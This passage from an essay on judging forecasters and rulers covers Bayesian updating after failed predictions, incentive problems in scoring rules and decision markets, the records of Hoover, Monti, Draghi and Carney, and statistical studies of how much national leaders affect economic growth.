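Some close calls may be real despite the double standard. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* that specific evidence can support some of them. He thinks the Bolsheviks would not have overthrown the Kerensky government if Lenin had died in early 1917, and in decades of reading about the period he has never found another party that seriously considered such a coup. Similar evidence can help test Tetlock's examples. The Soviet plotters did act in 1991, so the question is how close they came to succeeding. Testing the claim about de Klerk and Mandela requires evidence about who would have led in their place and what those people wanted.

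Experts can also practise seeing how the past might have gone differently. In a study published in 2001, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely it still was to end in violence. Experts who first considered other ways the crisis could have unfolded thought a violent end remained possible for longer. Those with a low need for closure changed their estimates most. They were also the most prone to the error foxes made about Canada, giving detailed scenarios probabilities that add up to too much, so the exercise can replace one mistake with another.

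### How far a failed forecast should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more exact way to judge the defences. For a failed prediction it can be written as:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of failure if the theory is right ÷ chance of failure if the theory is wrong)*

An imaginary expert in 1988 is 80% sure that the Soviet party will never share power, which is odds of 4 to 1. The expert sees a 90% chance that the regime will be harsher by 1993 if this theory is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The prediction of a harsher regime then fails. Failure had a 10% chance if the theory was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong, so the expert should divide the odds by six. That leaves odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%, which is half the expert's original confidence. If the prediction had come true, confidence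 should have risen to 90%.

Actual experts adjusted their beliefs less than this. Tetlock reports that hedgehogs made 19% of the required change after failures and 80% after successes, while foxes made 59% and 60%. Applying these averages to the imaginary expert gives the following results.

| Confidence in the theory, starting from 80% | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the prediction comes true | 90% | 86% | 88% |
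| If the prediction fails | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Average, weighted by the chance of each | 80% | 80% | 85% |

The last row matters most over a long career. By the expert's own figures, the prediction has an 80% chance of coming true, and someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect to become more confident on average by making it. Foxes adjust their confidence too little, but about equally after successes and failures. Hedgehogs make most of the adjustment they should after a success and little of it after a failure, so on average they become surer of their theory whether or not it is right.

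An expert who defends a failed prediction is in effect claiming that the formula should use different chances. If a pandemic or an earthquake would have ruined the prediction under any theory, failure was equally likely whether the theory was right or wrong, and confidence should stay at 80%. Arguing that politics is unpredictable also leaves confidence at 80%, but it means that a success would not have supported the theory either. Arguing that the outcome was improbable changes nothing, because the expert's own 10% already allows for bad luck, and confidence still falls because failure was six times as likely if the theory was wrong as if it was right.

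The near-miss defence falls in between. Suppose the expert had put the chance of the prediction failing through an unsuccessful coup at 5% if the theory was right and 10% if it was wrong. That leaves 5% and 50% for all other ways of failing. After an unsuccessful coup, the odds on the theory should fall only to 2 to 1, so confidence ends at 67% instead of 40%. But if the regime had reformed, confidence should have dropped to 29%. An expert can therefore fairly claim some credit for a near miss, but only by accepting a larger drop in confidence when a prediction fails without one.

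These calculations use numbers that experts gave in a questionnaire, perhaps without much thought. An expert who later realises that 90% was careless is right to correct it, but doing so admits overconfidence, and the expert should therefore give lower figures for the next prediction.

### Agreeing in advance on what counts as failure

Experts could remedy this by stating beforehand what would count as failure. They would name the event and the deadline, give a probability, list any conditions that would cancel the forecast, and say how likely the event would be if their theory were wrong. They are least likely to supply that last figure. Tetlock found that experts generally gave probabilities as though their own view were certainly correct.

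Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) recommends questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what the words meant. A forecast that a government will "back down" fails the test. Some forecasters dislike this rule because such phrases carry meaning that a precise substitute may lose. Here, "back down" means that the government will accept less than it said it wanted.

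Even a precisely worded forecast can leave room for dispute if it includes no margin of error. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured figure was about 370, which the forecaster could call a near miss and a critic could call a failure.

Repeated testing helps with such disputes. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the losing side in a forecasting tournament can play down one bad round, but faces growing pressure to reconsider if it keeps losing. This works for questions that resolve within months, but does little for a theory about the next 30 years, because its supporters can lose every short-range round and still say that the important test is yet to come.

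The experts the public hears most also have little reason to enter forecasting tournaments. Cato Unbound argues that even a small improvement in forecasting would be worth paying for, because lowering the chance of a two-trillion-dollar mistake by one in 100,000 is worth 20 million dollars. But that benefit would go to the public, while famous pundits who entered a tournament would risk reputations they had built without entering one.

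## From good forecaster or adviser to ruler

If the leading experts did enter forecasting tournaments and a few of them won year after year, citizens would know whose probabilities to trust, but not yet whom to put in charge. A ruler has to find the options, forecast the result of each, weigh those results against one another, and carry out the chosen option. A Brier score measures only the forecasting, and only on questions that someone else has written.

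### What a forecasting score leaves out

Imagine two ministers who have answered the same hundred questions and earned the same Brier score. Each is responsible for a town with a 20% chance of a flood this year, and a flood would cause 100 million euros of damage. Both ministers would correctly estimate the chance of a flood under any option they thought of.

| Option | Cost (millions) | Chance of a flood | Cost plus expected damage (millions) |
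|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| Build a wall | 15 | 10% | 25 |
| Lower the reservoir upstream | 3 | 8% | 11 |

The first minister considers only a wall, correctly decides that it isn't worth the money, and does nothing. The second asks the engineers for other ideas, learns about the reservoir, and saves the town 9 million euros on average. The ministers might also weigh the results differently. If householders would bear the flood damage, a minister who cared only about the treasury would leave the reservoir alone. And if the second minister's order reached the reservoir too late, the town would pay the 3 million and still face a 20% chance of a flood, which is worse than doing nothing.

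Somebody also has to decide which results are worth forecasting. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager who can keep an old software system or install a new one. The manager values a system that exceeds its target at 10, one that meets it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The new system is more likely to exceed the target but also more likely to fail badly, and on average the old one is slightly better, at 7.6 against 7.45. Suppose the expert combines the two kinds of failure and reports only their total chance, which is 30% for the old system and 25% for the new. A manager who assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely will value the old system at 7.1 and the new one at about 7.8, and will wrongly choose the new one even though every probability the expert gave was correct.

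Accuracy still matters, because bad forecasts limit how good a decision can be. If the second minister wrongly believed that lowering the reservoir would cut the chance of a flood only to 18%, the option would seem to cost 21 million, one million more than doing nothing. The minister would leave the reservoir alone, and neither good values nor efficient staff would recover the lost 9 million. A forecast of 15% would also be wrong but harmless, since the option would seem to cost 18 million and the minister would still choose it. Only the first error costs the town money, but the Brier score penalises it only about twice as much as the second.

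In principle, a score could match the decision exactly. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that any decision problem can be turned into a scoring rule that rewards forecasters by how much the decision-maker gains from acting on their forecasts. This is a strong argument for accuracy, but each problem needs its own rule. Voters can't learn from a general forecasting tournament how much harm a candidate's errors would do in decisions that nobody has foreseen.

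### Options that nobody tried

The table gives the chance of a flood under all three options, but a real town finds out only what happens under the one it chooses. The town can never score its adviser's forecasts about the other two, and this can reward the adviser for lying.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which a government adopts whichever of two programmes its adviser says is more likely to succeed. The adviser knows that the first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the adviser is judged by Brier score, where lower is better, an honest adviser sends the government to the first programme and can expect a score of 0.25. An adviser who claims that the first has only a 20% chance sends the government to the second, and can expect a score of 0.19 by truthfully giving that programme a 25% chance.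 Nobody can check the false forecast, because the government never tries the first programme. If the adviser does this for years, the scored forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, but the government will have adopted the worse programme every time.

Paying people to correct one another's forecasts creates a similar temptation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the rest. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) gives the example of a company forecasting how each of several marketing campaigns would affect its sales. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The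 market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70% and that B's is right. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast needed no correction. The expert does better by raising A's forecast to 70% and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, the expert is paid for improving A's forecast, and the false forecast for B goes unpunished because the bets on B are cancelled.

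Chen and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can guarantee a reward for honesty in such a market unless the decision-maker chooses partly at random, giving every option some chance. If an option has no chance of being chosen, an expert's score can't depend on whether what they say about it is true. The best option can still be by far the most likely. The rewards for unlikely options must be larger, to make up for how rarely anyone collects them. In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, a winning security that would normally pay one dollar pays ten if the chosen option had a one-in-ten chance.

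Few governments could accept these terms. A finance ministry would occasionally have to adopt a budget it believed to be harmful, and citizens would be right to object. Making the bad options rarer doesn't solve the problem, because an option chosen one time in a thousand needs rewards a thousand times the normal size. Hudson doubts that people could commit themselves to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and suggests instead giving each of two advisers their own score minus the other's. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the government towards a predictable programme, because that makes the rival's forecasts easier too. Hudson's main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities, but real advisers often disagree because they know different things. They might also agree to lie together.

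All these schemes assume that advisers care only about their scores. The computer scientist Boutilier studied experts who also care which option the decision-maker chooses, and found that they usually have a reason to misreport. Most people who advise governments care which option is chosen, and so does everyone who hopes to lead a government.

### When the adviser takes power

A forecaster who becomes a ruler also has new reasons to be inaccurate in public. A finance minister who privately thinks a recession has a 40% chance of happening may frighten investors by saying so and make the recession more likely. Voters reward confidence, and they vote before many policies have produced results.

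Rulers also have opponents who may try to make them fail, a problem that astronomers predicting an eclipse don't have. An opposition party, for example, may vote down a good reform to deny the government credit for it. Ministers and officials who depend on the ruler for promotion have a reason to agree with whatever the ruler already thinks, whereas an adviser usually has colleagues who lose nothing by disagreeing.

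Finally, an adviser's job can end with recommending that the reservoir be lowered, but the ruler has to find out who controls the gates, whether the law allows it, and what the farmers downstream will do. The ruler also takes the blame if any of this goes wrong.

### Hoover, Monti, Draghi and Carney

Herbert Hoover had one of the best records of any candidate for high office. During the First World War Hoover, a mining engineer, organised food for more than nine million people in occupied Belgium and northern France. His relief agency fed more than ten million people a day in the Russian famine of the early 1920s. He also spent seven years as secretary of commerce. Americans elected him president in 1928, and the stock market crashed within eight months of his taking office.

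Anyone who knew Hoover's record could have expected him to act quickly, and he did. Within weeks of the 1929 crash he called business leaders to the White House and asked them not to cut wages, and in 1932 he set up an agency to lend to troubled banks. But feeding Belgium had not tested his economic forecasts. In May 1930 he said he was convinced that "we have now passed the worst". Unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to above 20% by 1932. Relief work also had not shown how he would weigh competing aims. Governments had paid for most of the food in Belgium, yet Hoover long resisted federal payments to unemployed Americans because he feared they would weaken local responsibility. He also signed a large tariff increase that more than 1,000 economists had asked him to veto.

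The results of Herbert Hoover's presidency exaggerate his failure, since many other countries also fell into depression, and the Federal Reserve, which he didn't control, let thousands of banks collapse. They are still a warning against judging a future president by a record like his in Belgian relief, because that work had one aim that almost everybody shared, while a president's aims conflict.

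Mario Monti, an economist, was known as a tough European competition commissioner who fined Microsoft 497 million euros in 2004. He became Italy's prime minister in November 2011, when investors were demanding more than 7% a year to lend to the government for ten years. As his record suggested, he was willing to upset powerful interests, and within weeks he raised taxes and the pension age. But unlike a commissioner's decisions, which mostly need lawyers, a pension reform has to fit the lives of millions of people. Monti's government had overlooked many workers who had already agreed to leave their jobs and now faced years with neither a wage nor a pension. It first put their number at 65,000, but the state pension agency later counted about 390,000 who might be affected.

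In July 2012, after eight months of Monti's reforms, the ten-year interest rate was back above 6%. It fell to about 4.5% by the end of the year, after Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Monti's admirers gave him the credit for the fall. His reforms may have made it easier for Draghi to make that promise, so the two men's contributions are hard to separate. When Monti led a group of parties into the election of February 2013, it won only about 10% of the vote.

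Draghi became prime minister in February 2021, with nearly every large party in his coalition. His record suggested that he would be good at calming investors and running a complicated institution, and his government met its first two sets of targets for European recovery money on time. The economy also grew strongly in 2021, but almost any prime minister would have presided over a rebound after it shrank by about 9% in the first year of the pandemic. At the central bank, Draghi's promise had been enough to calm investors because the bank could create the money to back it, and the bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme that followed. As prime minister he depended on parties that could leave his coalition, and he resigned in July 2022 after three of them withdrew their support. The one large party that had stayed in opposition won the next election.

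Mark Carney's record as a ruler is still incomplete. He ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis and then the Bank of England, and became Canada's prime minister in March 2025 without having held elected office. His forecasting record was mixed. In August 2013 the Bank of England under Carney expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to 7%, but it fell below that level early the next year. Voters who chose him in April 2025 mainly wanted someone steady to deal with Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada.

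The pseudonymous commentator Unruly North (2026) writes in *Carney's Unfinished Test* that by September 2026 Carney's government had a stronger position in parliament and the economy showed signs of recovery, but talks with Washington had broken down again. The pollster Coletto (2026) reports in *Public Opinion for the Carney Government Is Still Strong* that 57% of Canadians approved of the government in November, but only 29% approved of how it was handling inflation and the cost of living, down from 38% in September. The inflation rating is poor for someone who spent 12 years in charge of controlling inflation. In *Why Carney Is Winning While Governments Closer to Home Are Losing*, Coletto explains that Canadians give Carney credit for protecting them from Trump and judge premiers and mayors on everyday costs. In a poll discussed by Fric and Fournier (2026) in *Carney Leads Poilievre on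 the Economy, Energy, and Even Crime*, 26% of Canadians named relations with the United States as the country's most important issue, more than chose any other issue. But approval is weak evidence of Carney's contribution, because nobody knows what terms his rival, Pierre Poilievre, would have got from Trump.

Carney's record as an expert has been the worst guide to his decisions as prime minister on climate policy. As a central banker he warned that financial markets were ignoring climate change, and he later became a United Nations climate envoy. On his first day as prime minister he moved to end the carbon charge on consumers. Climenhaga (2026) reports in *Is the political honeymoon over for Mark Carney?* that in December 2026 the economist Marc Lee argued that Carney's new climate plan sacrifices the climate. Lee wrote for a left-leaning think tank, and other economists may judge the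 plan differently. Carney need not have changed his mind about the danger, though. His speeches showed what he expected climate change to do, but not how much he would give up to prevent it when oil-producing Alberta and anxious consumers objected.

### Larger samples of leaders

Four famous cases can't show whether expertise usually helps. The best evidence that it does comes from *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011), which uses data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004. The paper focuses on leaders who left office through natural death or terminal illness, which happen regardless of how the economy is doing. Simply comparing educated and less educated leaders would mislead, because democracies are about 20% more likely to choose highly educated leaders (Besley and Reynal-Querol, *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*) and differ from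 dictatorships in many other ways. Annual growth fell by 0.713 percentage points on average after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate degree, and by 0.05 points after the loss of one without, as quoted in the blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011).

That is a large difference, but illness makes only the timing of a departure random, not which leaders have degrees. Educated leaders may have done better because of their families, parties or earlier careers. A degree is also a much cruder measure than a record of forecasts or decisions.

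The case for economists as leaders is weaker. Growth tends to improve after a leader with a background in economics replaces one without, and to worsen after other changes of leader. But new leaders often arrive just before a recovery, and countries may be especially likely to turn to economists when conditions are at their worst, as Italy did in 2021.

Companies provide a cleaner test of whether success in one job predicts success in the next, because they promote many people and measure their work. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011. The title refers to a satirical theory that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. The study measured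 managers' performance by comparing the same salesperson's sales under different managers. Subordinates sold 6.1% less under managers who had sold twice as much as other managers before promotion.

This does not prove that being good at selling makes people bad at managing. Firms usually promote a weak seller only if that person looks like an excellent manager, so the weak sellers who become managers are unusually promising. To account for this, Benson and colleagues looked at people who were probably promoted only because their firm was promoting many workers that month. The better sellers in this group also made worse managers, which means that firms were setting a lower standard of managerial promise for their best sellers. The study estimates that firms could have had managers who were 30% better if they had chosen them for managerial promise. One sign of that promise was experience of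 sharing sales with colleagues, which firms did not consistently reward. The 6.1% figure is imprecise, but the effect was slightly stronger among managers who moved to new teams.

Firms that promote their best salespeople may have a good reason to accept worse managers, since the hope of promotion makes everyone else sell harder. Voters don't have this reason, because central bankers don't need the chance of becoming prime minister to make them work. Benson and colleagues extend the point to politics in a column about the study, where they say the biggest moguls should hold the highest offices only if success in films or property carries over to government.

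Experience closer to the job of ruling may carry over better. Peveri (2022), in *The wise, the politician, and the strongman*, compared about 1,000 rulers who governed between 1931 and 2010 on six indicators of the quality of governance. Politicians who had held important offices before taking power tended to do well, academics had no significant effect on average, and military leaders did badly. They spent less on health and education and were more likely to ignore the constitution. Peveri also found that education is a weak guide to a leader's quality and that growth is a weak measure of performance. Both findings count against relying on the results about postgraduate degrees.

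Some of the gap between politicians and soldiers probably comes from differences between the countries they rule. Officers often seize power where institutions are already failing, while politicians can build long careers in high office only where institutions last.

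## National leaders and economic growth

Leaders claim credit for economic growth more often than for almost anything else. Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda all owe much of their reputation to it. People reason that if the economy grew while a leader was in charge, that leader must be good at running an economy. Economists can test this better than most claims about rulers, because they have yearly growth figures for well over a hundred countries and a thousand leaders.

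### Democrats, Republicans and the price of oil

*Presidents and the US Economy* (Blinder and Watson, 2016) compared growth over 16 American presidential terms, from Harry Truman's second to Barack Obama's first. Blinder and Watson counted the first three months of each term towards the previous president, because new presidents can't change the economy immediately. The economy grew by 4.33% a year under Democrats and 2.54% under Republicans, a gap of 1.79 percentage points. Of the 49 quarters in recession, 41 came under Republicans.

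Sixteen terms is a small sample, so Blinder and Watson checked whether the gap could be a coincidence. There are 11,440 ways to label seven of the terms Democratic and nine Republican, and only 146 of them, or 1.3%, produce a larger gap than the real one.

Blinder and Watson could not trace any of the growth gap between Democratic and Republican presidents to taxes, budget deficits or interest rates, though a voter could easily conclude from the gap that Democrats manage the economy better. Interest rates tended to rise under Democrats and fall under Republicans, so if monetary policy helped either party, it helped Republicans. Democrats also did not take over economies that were obviously about to boom. In the terms for which Federal Reserve staff forecasts exist, first-year growth was forecast to be 0.4 percentage points higher under Democrats but was actually 2.4 points higher.

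Circumstances explain much more. Between 1950 and 2013 the gap in growth between Democratic and Republican presidents was 1.72 percentage points. Blinder and Watson attribute 0.36 points of it to smaller jumps in the price of oil under Democrats, 0.38 to faster productivity growth and 0.13 to military spending, mostly for the Korean War. Together these explain about half the gap, or 56% if the same shock can have different effects under the two parties. For the period since 1963, oil, productivity and growth in Europe together explain 69% of a smaller gap. For example, the price of oil tripled during George W. Bush's second term, which had the slowest growth of the 16 terms.

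Some of these circumstances may be partly the presidents' own doing, since foreign policy can affect the price of oil and many policies can affect productivity. The productivity figure also depends on how productivity is measured, and another respected measure explains almost none of the gap. About half of the gap in the full period is unexplained, and better government could account for some of that. A voter who credited Democratic presidents with all 1.79 points would still be making a large mistake. Blinder and Watson's reshuffling of the party labels shows that the gap is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can't separate a president's contribution from the effect of oil prices.

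### Deaths in office

A better comparison would change only the leader. Elections and coups don't do this, because voters are more likely to re-elect a leader during a boom, and coups are less common when growth is high. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of these deaths didn't depend on the economy. The study of educated leaders later used the same idea.

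Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, since economic trouble may provoke an assassination, and another 20 for whom they lacked usable growth figures. For each of the remaining 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

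Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards. But growth changes a lot in poor countries anyway, and Jones and Olken warn that any single case may be a coincidence, so they tested whether growth changed more around the 57 deaths than it usually does in the same countries.

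It did. The variance of the changes, which is the average of their squares, was 31% higher around deaths than at other times. From this they could work out how much leaders differ. The typical yearly swing in growth in these countries, measured by the standard deviation, was 6 points. If one leader's quality is unrelated to the next one's, then:

*spread of leaders' contributions = 6 × √(0.31 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 points a year*

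The 5 is the number of years on each side of the leader's death. A spread of 1.5 means about one leader in six raises annual growth by at least 1.5 points compared with an average leader, and about one in six lowers it by at least as much. These effects are large, since an extra 1.5 points a year makes a country 16% richer after a decade than it would otherwise be.

Jones and Olken tested their result in several ways. When they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the unusual changes in growth disappeared. Earlier growth did not help predict the deaths. The result also held when they excluded the first year or two after each death, which they checked because a sudden death may disrupt a government whoever takes over.

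The method relies on 57 cases and compares each dead leader only with a successor. It cannot show which of the two was better than average. Growth fell by only 0.1 points on average after a death, because some successors did better and others did worse. Jones and Olken's results show that a particular president could deserve credit for a boom, but not whether he or she does.

### Reshuffling the leaders

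Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found a way to use all leaders, including those who left office alive. If leaders matter, growth should tend to change when the leader changes, and stay more alike within one leader's term. But growth will look somewhat alike within terms even if leaders do nothing, because booms and slumps last for several years and some leaders happen to govern during them. Berry and Fowler needed to know how much of this similarity to expect from luck. Their test has four steps:

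1. Describe every year of a leader's term by the leader's average growth, and calculate how much of the variation in growth these averages account for. Statisticians call this share *r*².
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each one's time in office.
3. Calculate *r*² again, as if the leaders had served in the shuffled order.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often a shuffled order gives a higher *r*² than the real one.

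Suppose a country grew by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Each leader's average matches growth in every year of their term, so *r*² is 1. If B had served first, A's years would have been the 4% and the 1%. Their average of 2.5% matches neither year, and *r*² would fall to 0.25. The actual order fits better, as it should if A was the better leader. If growth had instead fallen steadily, from 5% to 3% to 1%, *r*² would be 0.75 in either order, so neither leader would get credit or blame.

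Berry and Fowler tested whether leaders affect economic growth by shuffling the order of leaders within each country and checking whether the real order explained growth better. One country with two leaders can't prove much, because the real order will fit better half the time by luck, so they used about 150 countries, with data from 1876 to 2010. The *r*², the share of variation in growth explained by who was in power, was 0.275 for the real order and averaged 0.244 for the shuffled ones. Only three of 1,000 shuffles had a higher *r*² than the real order, which gives a P value of 0.003. So leaders do seem to matter, and this result doesn't depend on a few dozen leaders' deaths.

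Without the shuffles, *r*² can be very misleading. Berry and Fowler also studied the mayors of large American cities and found that mayors' averages accounted for 61% of the variation in employment growth. The figure was the same when they shuffled the mayors, so it isn't evidence of leadership.

Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. This figure is easy to misread because it comes from simulations that compare standard deviations, while statisticians more often compare variances. A typical yearly swing in growth is 6 percentage points, and 24% of that is about 1.5 points, which agrees with Jones and Olken. Measured by variance, leaders account for only about 6% of the variation in a country's growth from one year to the next, since (1.5 ÷ 6)² is about 0.06.

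The results also differ by type of government. Berry and Fowler found no sign of leader effects in countries that had always been democracies, where about half of the shuffled orders of leaders fit the growth data better than the real order did (P = 0.506). American governors had no detectable effect on their states' income or employment either, though state revenue and property crime did differ by governor. Sports coaches had the clearest effects of the leaders studied. They are also the easiest to judge, since a coach plays many games a season and everyone agrees that the aim is to win.

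Democratic leaders may matter even if a test finds no differences between them. Elections may filter out the worst candidates, leaving ones so similar in quality that replacing one with another changes little. The test can also miss small effects. But on this evidence, a voter choosing between two candidates in an established democracy has little reason to expect growth to depend much on the choice.

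### Finding the good ones

Knowing that leaders differ is much easier than knowing which ones are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure the contribution of every national leader since 1950. They borrowed a method from education, where researchers estimate how much individual teachers add to their pupils' test scores. Their model puts numbers on the equation for a ruler's record in the first section:

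*growth = leader's effect + country's effect + noise*

Growth here means growth per person compared with other countries in the same region in the same year, so a president of Mexico gets no credit for a boom across Latin America. The country's effect covers lasting conditions such as institutions and geography. Noise is whatever else moves growth in a single year. The model tends to give leaders too much credit, because it doesn't separate their effects from those of finance ministers or central bankers. For example, it attributes the "Brazilian miracle" of the early 1970s to Emílio Médici, Brazil's military president, though many people credit his finance minister, Delfim Netto.

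Nobody can check such estimates against the truth in real countries, so Easterly and Pennings first tested their methods on invented data. They gave leaders made-up effects with a spread of 1.5 points, then added country effects with a spread of 1 point and yearly noise of 5 points. The invented leaders served the same terms as the real ones. They then tried to recover the leaders' effects from the growth figures alone, and did this 500 times.

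| Way of judging a leader | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average growth in office | 3.22 |
| Treat all leaders as equal | 1.50 |
| Best combination of the growth figures | 1.28 |

Most voters and journalists judge leaders by average growth in office, which produces more than twice as much error as ignoring growth altogether. When one leader's average was a point higher than another's, the true difference was only 0.18 points on average. Even the best method, applied by someone who knows exactly how the data were generated, produces only about 15% less error than using no figures at all.

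The best method works by shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy individual score towards the average, by more the less reliable the score is. Leaving out the country effects, the formula is:

*weight on the leader's own record = L² ÷ (L² + N² ÷ years in office)*

*L* is the spread of leaders' effects and *N* is the yearly noise. With a spread of 1.5 and noise of 5, a leader's four-year record gets a weight of 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 6.25), or about 0.26. The other 0.74 goes to the average for all leaders, which is zero. The noise term shrinks slowly as good and bad years cancel out.

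The table applies the formula to a leader whose economy grew three percentage points a year faster than expected. The last column shows how far average yearly growth would have had to exceed expectations for an observer to be 95% confident that the leader had some effect.

| Years in office | Weight on own record | Best estimate of the leader's effect | Extra growth needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
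| 4 | 0.26 | 0.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 44 | 0.80 | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

A president with a single four-year term would need growth that almost no country has achieved. The weight reaches 0.8 after about 44 years in office, and very few people have ruled that long. These figures also overstate how informative the record is, because real observers have to separate the leader's effect from the country's.

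The same arithmetic explains regression to the mean, which some experts had expected to see among the superforecasters. If a president's first term was three points better than expected, the best guess is that a second term will be only 0.8 points better. Commentators will probably say that the president has run out of ideas, even if nothing about the president has changed.

Easterly and Pennings examined real data on 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth figures. They could distinguish the leader's effect from zero in only 44 cases. For the other 93%, growth figures don't show whether the leader helped or harmed the economy. The main cause is noise. In simulations with yearly noise of 1 point instead of 5, about 40% of leaders had an effect distinguishable from zero.

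The top leader was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. Income per person grew by almost 10% a year during his 15 years in office, and Easterly and Pennings credit him with 3.25 percentage points of that growth. Lee Kuan Yew also made the list, but Deng Xiaoping did not, because growth in China varied by more than six points from year to year and was also fast under most of its other leaders. Deng's case shows a weakness of the method. A leader who permanently changes a country will raise growth under later leaders too, and the model will attribute the improvement to the country instead of the leader.

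General Raoul Cédras, who led a coup in Haiti in 1991, appears among the worst leaders on the list. Other countries responded to the coup with trade sanctions that crippled the economy. Perhaps Cédras deserves the blame, since he provoked the sanctions, but he didn't impose them. Dwight Eisenhower also appears among the worst, partly because the model compared the United States with a Europe that was recovering rapidly from the war. The list changes with a different comparison group or source of growth figures.

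Even 44 may be too many. Five of the 44 are Japanese. Four of them, Shigeru Yoshida, Nobusuke Kishi, Hayato Ikeda and Eisaku Sato, were prime ministers at various times between 1952 and 1972, and all come out as excellent. The fifth, Junichiro Koizumi, took office in 2001 and comes out as one of the worst. A long boom that ended is a more likely explanation than four outstanding leaders within two decades. The model treats each year's noise as unrelated to the next year's, so a boom can look like a run of good leaders. Berry and Fowler criticise studies of this kind for this problem, which their shuffles address.

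Easterly and Pennings (2025) published a revised version of the paper with confidence intervals that don't require leaders' effects to follow a bell curve, and reached nearly the same conclusion. Relatively few leaders stand out, many of those who do are surprises, and average growth in office is "mostly useless" for measuring a leader's contribution.

### Do autocrats matter more?

Some economists and aid officials have defended autocracy by arguing that a good autocrat can push through reforms that a democratic leader could not. Jones and Olken's results seem to support half of this argument, that autocrats can affect growth more than democratic leaders can. They put the spread of leaders' effects among autocrats at 2.1 percentage points, and the effects were clearest where there were no political parties. In democracies, growth changed no more after a leader's death than at other times.

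Berry and Fowler found a similar but less clear pattern. The evidence for leader effects was borderline in the 29 countries that had always been autocracies (P = 0.053) and strong in the 89 that had switched between autocracy and democracy (P = 0.006). The estimated effects were similar in size, about 2 points in the first group and 1.5 points in the second. The evidence may be weaker for the first group only because it included fewer countries.

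Easterly and Pennings find a smaller difference. They estimate a spread of 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 in established democracies, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The studies probably disagree about democracies because their methods differ. Easterly and Pennings look for years of similar growth under the same leader, which long booms can also produce, while Jones and Olken look only at what happens when a leader dies. Neither of the other two studies finds an effect in democracies, which is a reason to doubt that the 1.04 is all due to leadership.

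Growth figures are weaker evidence about an individual autocrat than about an individual democrat, even if autocrats affect growth more. Yearly noise is about 5.0 percentage points in autocracies and 2.6 in established democracies, and some autocracies also exaggerate their growth. The shrinkage formula, using Easterly and Pennings's separate estimates for the two groups, gives a weight of 0.39 to a democratic leader's four-year record and 0.23 to an autocrat's. Democrats were 27% of the leaders in the 2020 study but 36% of those who stood out (16 of 44).

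Autocrats tend to stay in office longer than democratic leaders. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 5% of autocratic leaders left office in a given year, compared with 27% of democratic ones. A longer record averages out more of the noise, but it also leaves fewer years under other leaders for comparison. Robert Mugabe ruled Zimbabwe for about two-thirds of the years in Easterly and Pennings's data, so it is hard to say how much of the country's poor performance was due to him rather than to the country's other circumstances.

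None of this favours autocracy as a way to get growth. If autocrats' results vary more, a country takes a bigger risk by accepting one, and it will gain only if it can pick a good one or remove a bad one. Rizio and Skali (2020) looked for autocrats with better than average growth between 1858 and 2010, and found them only about as often as would be expected by chance. Lee Kuan Yew is weak evidence for autocracy because its supporters choose him after seeing how Singapore turned out.

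### Counting decisions instead

Economic growth reflects thousands of decisions and everything else that happens to an economy. Counting how many of a ruler's important decisions were right removes some of this noise, but it may leave too few decisions to judge the ruler reliably.

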